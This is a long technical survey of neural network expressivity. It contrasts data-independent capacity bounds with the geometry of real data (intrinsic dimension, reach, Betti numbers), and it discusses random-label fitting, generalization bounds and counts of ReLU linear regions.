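# Expressivity of neural networks and the geometry of their inputs: what capacity bounds leave out about classifying real data

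## Capacity, the shape of data, and the terms that measure them

The expressivity of a neural network architecture is the range of functions it can compute with different choices of weights. Theorists have studied it at least since 1989, when George Cybenko proved that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Much of the work since then consists of capacity bounds, which are limits on what a whole class of networks can represent or fit, stated without reference to a particular data set. A typical bound depends on the number of neurons, the number of layers and the number D of input coordinates (for an image, the number of pixel values).

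Real inputs probably do not fill the space that those D coordinates span. Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static, and many researchers hold that natural images lie on or near a set of much lower dimension (the manifold hypothesis). If they are right, a network that classifies images only has to be correct on a very thin part of its input space. A bound that covers the whole space may then have little bearing on how large the network must be or whether it will work.

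### Networks and classifiers

The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks (for "rectified linear unit"). A neuron in such a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols it computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b). The output neuron, in the model that Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, uses, leaves out the maximum and passes on the plain sum. Neurons sit in layers. The number of layers is the depth L, the number of neurons in the widest layer is the width, and the total number of neurons is the size. Each neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so the whole network computes a continuous function made of linear pieces. (Counting those pieces has become a measure of expressivity in its own right.)

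A binary classifier assigns every input to one of two classes. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, turns a network into a classifier by assigning class 1 to inputs where the output is at least 1/2 and class 0 to all others. Yao, Goswami and Chen (2024), in *A Theoretical Study of Neural Network Expressive Power via Manifold Topology*, start from the data. Inputs of class 1 lie on a set M₁ and inputs of class 0 on a disjoint set M₀. The network has to approximate the function that equals 1 on M₁ and 0 on M₀, the two class manifolds.

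That target jumps from 0 to 1, while a ReLU network is continuous, but a continuous function can still separate the classes if they lie some distance g apart. The function max(0, 1 − dist(x, M₁)/g) is continuous and equals 1 on M₁ and 0 on M₀. Any network that approximates it with error below 1/2 on both sets classifies every point in them correctly. Theorems about approximating continuous functions therefore also apply to classes with a gap between them.

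### Universal approximation and its price

The best known of those theorems is universal approximation, whose versions are collected in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026). It states that for any continuous function f on the D-dimensional unit cube and any error ε > 0, there is a network with one hidden layer whose output differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube. Cybenko proved this for S-shaped neurons. Leshno and colleagues later showed that it holds for a continuous neuron function exactly when that function is not a polynomial, so it holds for ReLU. In one dimension, a ReLU network can approximate f by adding ramps. The difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays level, and a sum of enough ramps of different heights and steepness can follow any continuous curve as closely as needed.

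The theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons, but Yarotsky bounds it for functions with s derivatives, all bounded by 1. He constructs a ReLU architecture with at most about ε^(−D/s) · log(1/ε) neurons and weights, up to a constant that depends on D and s. The construction covers the cube with a grid of (N+1)^D overlapping patches, approximates f on each patch by a polynomial, and builds a small subnetwork for each polynomial. N grows like ε^(−1/s), and each subnetwork needs only about log(1/ε) neurons, so the network's size comes almost entirely from the number of patches. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, D is 784, and even the coarsest grid (N = 1, with patches only at the cube's corners) has 2^784 patches, or about 10^236.

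The exponential growth in parameters is unavoidable, at least for the task that the theorem sets. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2026), in *Neural Networks With Dense Computational Graphs Are Not Universal Approximators*, adapt a lower bound of Yarotsky's to functions that change no faster than their inputs. The argument uses the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that networks of one architecture can label in every possible way. The cube has room for a grid of at least (6ε)^(−D) points, spaced far enough apart that a function of this kind can go up at any chosen points and down at the rest. An architecture that approximates all such functions to within ε can therefore produce every labelling of the grid, so its VC dimension is at least the number of grid points. But a ReLU architecture with W parameters has VC dimension at most c·W² for some constant c, so W is at least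 c^(−1/2) · (6ε)^(−D/2). With D = 784 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10^87 parameters, up to the constant factor.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calls this exponential growth by its standard name, the curse of dimensionality. For functions with s bounded derivatives, the network size known to suffice is close to the size known to be necessary. *Blessing of Dimensionality for Approximating Sobolev Classes on Manifolds* (2024) compares Yarotsky's upper bound with a lower bound of order ε^(−D/s), and the two differ only by a logarithmic factor.

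Universality also depends on leaving the weights unrestricted. The main theorem of Rauchwerger and colleagues concerns networks of fixed depth in which every weight stays below a constant B and every layer divides its sums by the size of the network, so that a few neurons cannot dominate. A network of bounded size can approximate any such network, however wide, so extra width eventually stops adding functions. These networks cannot approximate some slowly changing functions at any width. However, even the smallest case the theorem covers (L = 2, B = 4, one output) requires more than 18 billion input coordinates, so the theorem does not apply directly to image classifiers of ordinary size.

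### What the bounds quantify over

These results differ in what they hold for, and most misreadings of them come from swapping a "for some" with a "for every".

- Universal approximation: for every continuous function and every error, there are some size and some weights that achieve it.
- A size bound such as Yarotsky's: for every error there is one architecture that can, with suitable weights, approximate every function in the class.
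- A VC dimension of at least m: for some set of m points, and for every labelling of that set, there are suitable weights.
- A maximum count of linear pieces: for some weights, the network has that many pieces somewhere in input space.

None of these results takes the actual inputs into account. A single architecture needs the 10^87 parameters above to be able to approximate every slowly changing function on the whole cube. Telling handwritten threes from eights requires only one function, and it has to be accurate only on images of threes and eights.

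Another form of data-dependent bound guarantees that, for any two classes with certain properties, some network whose size depends on those properties can separate them. For example, *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows that a finite ReLU network can separate two sets with a positive margin exactly when each set can be covered by finitely many closed convex pieces, with every piece of one class a positive distance from every piece of the other. Two hidden layers are always enough when this condition holds. Bounded classes meet it whenever there is a positive gap between them, and they need only one hidden layer. One hidden layer can fail for unbounded classes. For example, if the eight octants of three-dimensional space are pulled apart so that neighbours are separated by a gap of 2, and are assigned to the two classes alternately like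 the squares of a chessboard, no network with one hidden layer of any finite width classifies all eight correctly.

Liu and Yang then draw the weights of both hidden layers at random and ask how wide the layers must be for a linear output to separate the classes with high probability. With the other quantities fixed, the sufficient widths grow at most linearly in the number of dimensions that the differences between opposite pieces span, whatever D is. But the widths can grow exponentially as the gap shrinks relative to the pieces' distance from the origin, and the second layer's width can grow exponentially in the number of pieces in one class. The bound avoids exponential growth in D but can grow exponentially in these other ways, so whether it is an improvement depends on the data.

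### Two clusters and two spirals

For example, suppose class 0 fills a disc of radius 1 around the point (−3, 0) in the plane, and class 1 fills a disc of radius 1 around (3, 0). A single neuron, max(0, x₁), outputs 0 on the whole left disc and at least 2 on the whole right disc, so a threshold of 1/2 classifies every point correctly.

Suppose class 0 lies on a spiral that starts a little way from the origin and winds outward for n full turns, and class 1 lies on the same spiral rotated by half a turn. A straight line through the origin meets each spiral 2n times, and the labels alternate along the 4n crossings, so the label changes 4n − 1 times. Along this line, each neuron in a single hidden layer has at most one kink, so a network with m hidden neurons computes a function with at most m + 1 straight pieces. Each piece can cross the threshold only once, so m + 1 must be at least 4n − 1,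 and the network needs at least 4n − 2 hidden neurons.

The counting argument comes from Telgarsky, who applied it to points with alternating labels on an interval. It also shows where depth helps. With l layers of at most m neurons each, his limit on the number of pieces along a line is (2m)^l. Spirals of 100 turns force at least 398 neurons on a network with one hidden layer, whereas for three layers the same count rules out only widths below four. (It does not follow that width four is enough.)

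Both tasks have D = 2, and every capacity bound for networks on the plane is the same for both. The difference between one neuron and 4n − 2 comes entirely from where the points are. The proof for the spirals used a capacity bound, the limit on straight pieces along a line, but this bound was informative about the spirals only when combined with the 4n − 1 label changes in the data.

### Dimension, reach and holes

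To include such facts in a theorem, we need numbers that describe the shape of a set, usually a manifold. A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. The number d is its intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on the set. The ambient dimension D is the number of coordinates used to describe each point. A circle drawn in the plane has d = 1 and D = 2, and the surface of a ring doughnut in three-dimensional space has d = 2 and D = 3.

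Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, illustrate the difference with photographs of painted faces. Suppose the faces vary in ten ways, such as painting style, the shape of the nose or the background. Then the manifold of faces has dimension d = 10, while the pixel space has dimension D of about 3.2 million, one for each pixel value. A straight line in pixel space between two faces passes through images that are not faces, while a path along the manifold gradually changes one face into the other.

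The reach τ of a set reflects how sharply the set bends and how close it comes to itself, which intrinsic dimension does not. *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* (Aamari, Kim and colleagues, 2017) follows Herbert Federer in defining the reach as the largest number τ such that every point closer than τ to the set has a unique nearest point on the set. A circle of radius r has reach r, because the only point in the plane without a unique nearest point on the circle is its centre, which is at distance r from every point of the circle. A straight segment, like any closed convex set, has infinite reach.

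Aamari and colleagues prove that the reach τ of a smooth, closed-up manifold comes either from a point where the manifold curves with radius τ or from a bottleneck, where two parts face each other across a gap of 2τ. The bottleneck matters most for classification, because the two parts may belong to different classes. If two separate pieces have closest points a and b at distance g, then the midpoint between a and b is g/2 from both. No other point of either piece is nearer to the midpoint, since otherwise the pieces would be closer together than g. The midpoint therefore has two nearest points, so the joint reach of the pieces is at most g/2. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (2024) uses the same idea to define a "global reach" for general closed sets, as half the smallest distance between two points of the set with an empty ball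 between them.

Betti numbers count features that survive any stretching or bending. β₀ is the number of connected pieces, β₁ the number of loops and β₂ the number of enclosed hollows. A filled disc has β₀ = 1 and no loops, while a circle has β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 1. Two separate circles have β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 2. A hollow sphere has β₀ = 1, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1. Yao and colleagues measure a manifold's topological complexity by the sum of its Betti numbers, β, which is 4 for the pair of circles.

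The clusters and the spirals rank differently under these measures. By intrinsic dimension the spirals are simpler, with d = 1 against d = 2 for the discs. The Betti numbers are the same for both, since each data set consists of two pieces without loops, but the reach differs. The two discs have a joint reach of 2. If the spirals wind out to radius 4, so that they occupy about the same area as the discs, neighbouring arms lie less than 2/n apart and the joint reach is below 1/n. As n grows, the reach shrinks and the required number of neurons rises correspondingly. But a small reach does not by itself mean that a large network is needed. Two long parallel segments that lie very close together have a tiny joint reach, and one neuron separates them.

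### The criticism

Several researchers have argued that expressivity theory takes too little account of the shape of data. Yao and colleagues write that general size bounds are loose because the analyses are often "oblivious to the intrinsic structure of the data". They fault a 2014 result by Bianchini and Scarselli for "neglecting any consideration of input manifold". That result bounds the Betti numbers of the decision regions a network can produce, where a decision region is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. Yao and colleagues say more mildly that work on linear regions, by Hanin and Rolnick and by Grigsby and Lindsey, concentrates on the network's own capabilities without considering the input data extensively. Tiwari and Konidaris write that most theoretical analysis is "agnostic to data geometry", with exceptions including papers by Shaham and colleagues, Schmidt-Hieber,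 and Cloninger and Klock. To address this, Tiwari and Konidaris count linear regions on the data manifold, and Yao and colleagues prove a size bound that contains β and τ.

The complaint is about the relevance of the capacity bounds, which nobody disputes are true. It applies most strongly to bounds on the network size needed to approximate every function, because that size can be arbitrarily larger than the size needed for one classifier. It applies less to limits on what a network can compute with any choice of weights. Those limits hold on every data set, but it is still unclear whether real data ever reach them, as the spirals do.

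### Representing, learning and generalising

A size bound that takes geometry into account is still a statement about which weights exist. Berzal ends his survey by warning that approximation theorems don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights, or that a network trained on finite data will do well on other data. There are three separate questions: whether some network of the given size can represent the classifier, whether training finds such a network from the available examples, and whether the trained network is right on new inputs. The terms used make these questions easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues, for instance, measure error by the "true risk", the average squared error over the whole data distribution. Their theorem is about representation, because it concerns a network that they construct by hand, even though "true risk" sounds like a measure of performance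 on new inputs.

Experiments on spirals illustrate the difference between what a network can represent, what training finds, and how well the trained network classifies new points. A classic benchmark has 194 points on two spirals of three turns each. By the counting argument, a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 10 ReLU neurons to classify them. According to *General Backpropagation Algorithm for Training Second-order Neural Networks* (2017), Lang and Witbrock reported that a standard network, with connections only from one layer to the next, could not classify these points. They succeeded with three hidden layers of five neurons each and shortcut connections that skip layers. Since a large enough standard network can represent the spirals, the failure must have come from training or from the size of the networks they tried. In a later experiment in *Intelligent Matrix Exponentiation*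 (2020), a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each fitted 2,000 noisy points on a double spiral perfectly after 1,000 passes through the data. That network could therefore represent the classification of those points, and training found suitable weights. The experimenters wanted only to look at the class boundaries and held back no test points, so the perfect fit is not evidence of how well the network would classify new ones.

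## Networks that fit random labels

If a network could fit almost any labels, its perfect fit to the training examples is not evidence that it will perform well on new ones. Statistical learning theory measures this ability by the VC dimension. For example, straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen.

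*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the central theorem, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971. Suppose the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension and there are enough training examples, then with high probability every classifier in the class has nearly the same error on the training data as on new data. This property is called uniform convergence, and the number of examples it requires grows with the VC dimension.

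### The capacity of a real network

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and biases in L layers lies between c·WL log(W/L) and C·WL log W, for some constants c and C. The lower bound comes from a network that uses its weights as a lookup table. The points form a grid of n rows and m columns, and the m labels in each row become the binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for a point's row, and the later layers read that weight's digits until they reach the point's column. Extra layers let the network read more digits, so the bound depends on depth as well as the number of weights.

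One network from the experiments described below has three hidden layers of 512 neurons, takes 2,352 input coordinates, and was trained on 50,000 images. With a single output, which makes it a binary classifier, it has 1,730,561 weights and biases in four layers. By the explicit version of Bartlett and colleagues' upper bound, its VC dimension is then at most about 116 million.

A simple construction shows that the VC dimension is large enough to matter, which an upper bound alone can't show. The construction starts with points in general position, meaning that no 2,353 of them lie on a common hyperplane, labeled in any way. It splits the smaller class into groups of at most 2,352 points and passes a hyperplane through each group that misses all the other points. Three neurons can compute a narrow ridge that is positive on this hyperplane and zero at every point outside the group. The first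 layer has room for 170 ridges, which can cover 399,840 points, and the later layers only have to pass on their sum. The network can therefore label almost 800,000 points in every way, 16 times the number of training images. With a VC dimension this large, the theorem gives no guarantee about a perfect fit to 50,000 images.

### Random labels and noise images

Whether training actually finds such arbitrary fits is a separate question, and Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested it on two standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on labels drawn at random, without changing the training settings. Two of the designs, Inception and AlexNet, are convolutional, which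 means that they apply the same small filters all over the image. The others are fully connected. These are the accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report with all explicit regularization (techniques meant to discourage overfitting) switched off:

| Network and data | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
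| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels is necessarily at chance, because the labels of new images are unrelated to the images. Training accuracy, however, was surprisingly high, and random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. Even with two common regularization techniques switched on, Inception V3 fitted 91% of the random labels on ImageNet. The full set of regularization techniques did raise test accuracy on the true labels, from 59.80% to 77.84%.

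Zhang and colleagues also kept the true labels but altered the images. They applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image, applied a different shuffle to each image, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training set. A fixed shuffle only reorders the coordinates, so it preserves every distance between images. Inception began to fit the noise images sooner than real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same category, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels.

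A short proof in the same paper shows how few weights are enough to fit arbitrary labels. The n training points have different positions along some direction a, and are numbered in order of position. Neuron j outputs max(0, a·x − bⱼ), with bⱼ just below the position of point j, so it is zero on all earlier points. The first output weight can therefore be set to fit point 1, the second to fit point 2 without changing the output for point 1, and so on. If the direction shared by all the neurons is counted once, the network has D weights for the direction, n biases and n output weights, or 2n + D in total. For CIFAR-10 this comes to 102,352, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table. The construction works for any distinct points, whatever shape they form.

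### What the experiments rule out

The small Inception network classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels. Both runs used the same architecture, images and training procedure. The VC dimension and every other property of the network class were also the same, so none of these properties can explain the difference. The capacity bounds still hold, but they are too weak to be informative about either run.

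Shuffling the labels does not change the images, so the intrinsic dimension of the image set, its reach and its Betti numbers were also the same in both runs. If networks did well on photographs only because photographs lie near a low-dimensional set, they would do equally well with random labels. Low dimension may still help explain their success, but only in combination with some property of the labels.

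The runs differ in how the classes are arranged among the inputs. Under random labels, about nine in ten neighbours of any image belong to another class. Under the true labels, neighbours share a class more often, even before any training. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) passed CIFAR-10 images through a network with random weights and classified each one by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. This classified about 37% of the images correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

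A size bound can reflect this difference if it depends on properties of the classes as well as of the inputs as a whole. For example, random labels increase the widths in Liu and Yang's theorem because they bring the classes closer together and break them into more convex pieces. But that theorem concerns the size of network that can represent the labels, and the networks here were large enough for either labelling.

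### How training differs on real and random data

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found several signs that a network does not memorize real data example by example, even though the same network can fit both true and random labels. They trained a network for one pass through the data from 100 different random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, some examples were nearly always classified correctly and others nearly always misclassified. With noise images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce, as if every example were equally hard.

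They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, and fell as it went on to fit the wrong labels. Over the same period, class boundaries moved closer to the data. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of images whose predicted class they could change by altering each pixel value by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. (Counts of linear regions offer another way to compare networks trained on true and random labels.)

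The time needed to fit noise, relative to real data, also grew with the size of the training set, which qualifies the finding that random labels are easy to fit. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could hinder the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones. From these results, the researchers concluded that a measure of capacity that ignores the data set is unlikely to explain generalization, even if it covers only functions that training can reach.

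### Bounds that use the trained weights

One reply is to measure the trained network instead of the whole class of networks. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) does this with margins. The margin of an example is the network's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. A large margin means little if the network's outputs change steeply everywhere, so the paper divides the margin by a complexity R. R is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, times a correction for how far the weights are from chosen reference values.

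Their theorem bounds the error on new data by the share of the n training examples with margin at most γ, plus a term of order ‖X‖R/(γn) up to logarithmic factors, plus a small allowance for sampling. ‖X‖, the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths, grows like √n, so the second term shrinks like 1/√n if R and γ stay fixed.

Unlike the VC dimension, these quantities depend on the labels. When Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the normalized margins were clearly smaller with random labels than with true ones. The measure was less successful on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The margins there looked like those for random labels on CIFAR-10, even though networks can learn CIFAR-100; Göring and colleagues report one with a test error of 19.4%.

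Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raised a more basic objection. They trained five-layer networks on growing subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of examples. The bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weight norms in them grew with the training set. A bound that gets worse with more data can't be tracking the reason why the network gets better. (The networks took one example per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.)

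Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence itself, using an example in which the shape of the classes is known exactly. The two classes lie on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons learned to tell them apart, and its test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, up to about 60,000 of them, because its boundary bulged around each training point and took in the nearest part of the other sphere.

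Random test points almost never fall in these bulges, so the bulges barely affect test accuracy. But the moved points have exactly the same distribution as a fresh training set. Uniform convergence would require the network's error on almost all possible training sets to be close to its true error, yet its error on this equally likely set is 100%. Even if the class contains only networks that training produces, all with test error below ε, the best uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

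This does not rule out every bound based on trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that their argument covers two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions. They add that explicit regularization might restore uniform convergence, and they suggest other tools, such as the stability of training when the data change slightly.

### Where these bounds stand in 2025 and 2026

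Norms are still unreliable measures of generalization. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tracked the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths through a network. For one network trained on images of clothing, changing the optimizer lowered the norm from about 10^5 to about 10^(−1), and reducing the learning rate raised it back to 10^5 or more, while the test error barely changed.

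The measure that did best in their tests is based on the probability that randomly drawn weights would fit the training set. The resulting bound rises smoothly with the share of corrupted labels and ranks data sets correctly by difficulty. However, Zhang and Louis compute it with an approximation that leaves out the features a network learns. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) gives a bound that adds up loss gradients during training. This bound also rises with label noise in a small network trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs.

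Researchers disagree about how far existing theory explains these results. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that it already does, because a flexible class is harmless if the learner has a soft preference for simpler functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of a class, and that no such theorem exists for properties of a single trained network, such as a low norm. Some of the bounds Wilson relies on do treat functions individually, and are looser for functions that were less probable under a prior fixed before seeing the data. But such a bound is tight only if the prior favours functions that suit the task, so it still depends on an assumption about the data, expressed in the prior.

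Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, also give each trained network its own complexity, based on how many directions its learned features effectively use. In their experiments, this complexity falls as networks get larger. But their unconditional theorem includes the unknown data distribution, and computing the bound from the training sample alone requires a further condition that they leave as an open problem.

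The bounds of Göring and colleagues come much closer to the actual error. For a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they guarantee an error of at most 12.4%, while the test error is 4.3%. The researchers train five more networks, each on four fifths of the data, and use the remaining fifth to measure the error of a nearest-neighbour vote in the last hidden layer. To this error they add how often the vote disagrees with the network it is based on and how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. Because the guarantee relies on held-out examples, it is closer to a careful test than to an explanation of why a good fit carries over to new data.

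In their experiment most relevant to random labels, they trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with an added penalty that pushed images of the same class apart in every hidden layer. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. All the labels were correct, so a network can also memorize correctly labelled data if its hidden layers do not keep images of the same class together. Their experiment leaves open how ordinary training produces this grouping.

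## Counting the linear pieces of a network, in principle and on data

The number of linear pieces is a measure of expressivity that, unlike the VC dimension, also applies to a single network with fixed weights. Researchers can therefore compare the maximum number of pieces an architecture allows with the number a trained network has, and can count only the pieces in the part of the input space where the data lie. Pieces are natural to count because, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes it, training a ReLU network is "essentially performing a piecewise linear regression", in which the architecture limits the choice of functions.

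### How ReLUs cut up the input space

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on at a hyperplane, so a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons divides its input space with m hyperplanes and computes one linear function in each region.

With two inputs the hyperplanes are lines, and the regions are easy to count. A new line that crosses k earlier lines at k different points passes through k + 1 regions and cuts each of them in two. So m lines, no two of them parallel and no three through the same point, make 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 regions. Three lines make 7 regions and 60 lines make 1,831. For D inputs the number is

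C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, D),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m hyperplanes. This is about m^D/D! when m is much larger than D, and exactly 2^m when m is at most D. No choice of weights gives a single hidden layer more regions than this, and almost every choice gives exactly this many.

A neuron in a later layer receives a piecewise linear function of the input, so its boundary is a hyperplane that can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, draw an example with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first three neurons make seven regions, and the fourth neuron's boundary forms a closed ring around the central triangle. The ring cuts each of the six outer regions in two, for a total of 13 regions, whereas a fourth straight line could have produced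 at most 11.

The word "region" can mean two slightly different things. An activation region is a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on, and it is always convex. A linear region, on which the network computes one linear function, can consist of several activation regions, for example where a whole layer outputs zero. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and for almost all weights the two numbers are close. Since each of the network's N neurons is either on or off, neither number can exceed 2^N.

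### The maximum for deep networks

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how a deep network can have far more regions than a shallow one with the same number of neurons. Their construction folds the input space. For one coordinate x, the sum

max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 1) + 2max(0, x − 2) − …

with p terms rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2, and so on up to x = p. It lays p intervals on top of one another, so whatever the next layer does on the interval from 0 to 1 appears p times in the original input.

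One example is a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The first layer uses ten neurons for each coordinate and maps 10 × 10 = 100 squares onto a single unit square. The second layer does the same to that unit square, so the two layers together map 10,000 small squares of the input onto one unit square. The 20 neurons of the third layer divide this unit square with 20 lines into 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. Each of the 10,000 small squares contains a copy of all 211, so the network has at least 2,110,000 linear regions, whereas a network with a single hidden layer of 60 neurons has at most 1,831.

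In general, with l hidden layers of n neurons each, and n at least D, the maximum is at least

⌊n/D⌋^(D(l−1)) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, D)],

where ⌊n/D⌋ is n/D rounded down. This grows exponentially with depth. It cannot be very far from the true maximum in the example, because inside any region of the earlier layers, 20 new neurons draw at most 20 straight lines and make at most 211 pieces. Three layers can therefore make at most 211³ regions, or about 9.4 million. Su, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*, use the same multiplication for two layers of three neurons, which gives a limit of 7 × 7 = 49.

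The limit on the number of linear pieces is smaller along a straight line. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a ReLU network with layers of n₁, …, n_l neurons has at most (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)⋯(n_l + 1) pieces on a line, which is 9,261 for three layers of 20. This is tighter than Telgarsky's limit of (2m)^l for l layers of m neurons. To separate two spirals of 100 turns, a network with three hidden layers needs at least seven neurons per layer under the new limit, compared with at least four under Telgarsky's.

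Montúfar and colleagues knew that their weights look very special. They point out that any sufficiently small change in the weights leaves at least as many regions, because every region has positive volume and a slight change can shrink it but not eliminate it. Randomly drawn weights therefore have a positive probability of producing 2,110,000 regions, though they concede that this probability may be very small.

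### What random weights produce

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculated the average number of linear pieces over random weights instead of the maximum. Along a line through the input space, this average is proportional to the number of neurons and to the length of the line, at any depth.

A neuron starts a new piece wherever its input z crosses the level, set by the neuron's bias, at which it switches on. Let V be the total distance that z moves up and down along the line. If the bias is random, the average number of crossings is at most V times the highest density of the bias distribution. When the slopes are moderate and the biases are reasonably spread out, this bound is constant per unit of length. Each neuron then adds a few pieces to the total, whichever layer it is in, so the number of pieces doesn't multiply with each layer.

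The second paper by Hanin and Rolnick, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extends this to regions of full dimension. It assumes that the weights and biases have continuous distributions and that two constants exist:

- C_grad limits the gradients. For every neuron, every input x and every power m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m.
- C_bias limits how tightly the biases cluster. The joint density of any k biases, given all the other weights and biases, is at most C_bias^k.

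Then in any large enough cube, the average number of activation regions per unit volume is at most (T·N)^D/D! if the number of neurons N is at least D, and at most 2^N otherwise. T depends only on C_grad and C_bias. With the usual random starting weights, C_grad stays bounded if the network is not too deep for its width.

Hanin and Rolnick's heuristic argument and experiments suggest, but do not prove, that a network with N neurons and D inputs has about N^D/D! regions over the whole space, the same as for a single hidden layer. A network with two inputs and three layers of 20 neurons should then have about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions, less than a thousandth of what the folding construction achieves.

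The theorem does not rule out the folding network, because that network has large gradients. If the input is the unit square, each folding layer moves a coordinate from 0 to 1 or back ten times within one unit of length, which multiplies the slope by ten. Shrinking the zigzags through the weights would keep the slopes small, but the next layer's biases would then have to fall within a correspondingly narrow range. Either way, the weights and biases of many neurons have to match. Hanin and Rolnick show how fragile such arrangements can be with Telgarsky's sawtooth network, which makes 2^n teeth with 3n + 4 neurons. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the teeth. This is compatible with Montúfar and colleagues' point about small changes, because a change that leaves the linear pieces intact may have to be much smaller than 0.1.

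The case N < D matters for images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so for a network of 60 neurons the theorem allows 2^60 regions, the maximum for any weights. A single hidden layer of 60 random neurons reaches this maximum. For small networks, typical and maximal counts therefore need not differ in the full pixel space. They do differ on lines and planes through that space, where Hanin and Rolnick counted regions, and they could also differ on data of low intrinsic dimension.

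### Counts during training

Nothing guarantees that C_grad and C_bias stay bounded during training, so training could in principle produce the large, coordinated gradients that random weights lack. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The networks started with about one region per neuron. The number fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value. The average distance from a random point to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

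Hanin and Rolnick found much the same on planes through the origin and two training images. A network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons started near the predicted 1,800 regions and stayed close to that number for 20 passes through the data. Restricted to such a plane, the network is a two-input network with the same hidden layers, so with suitable weights it could have more than two million regions there.

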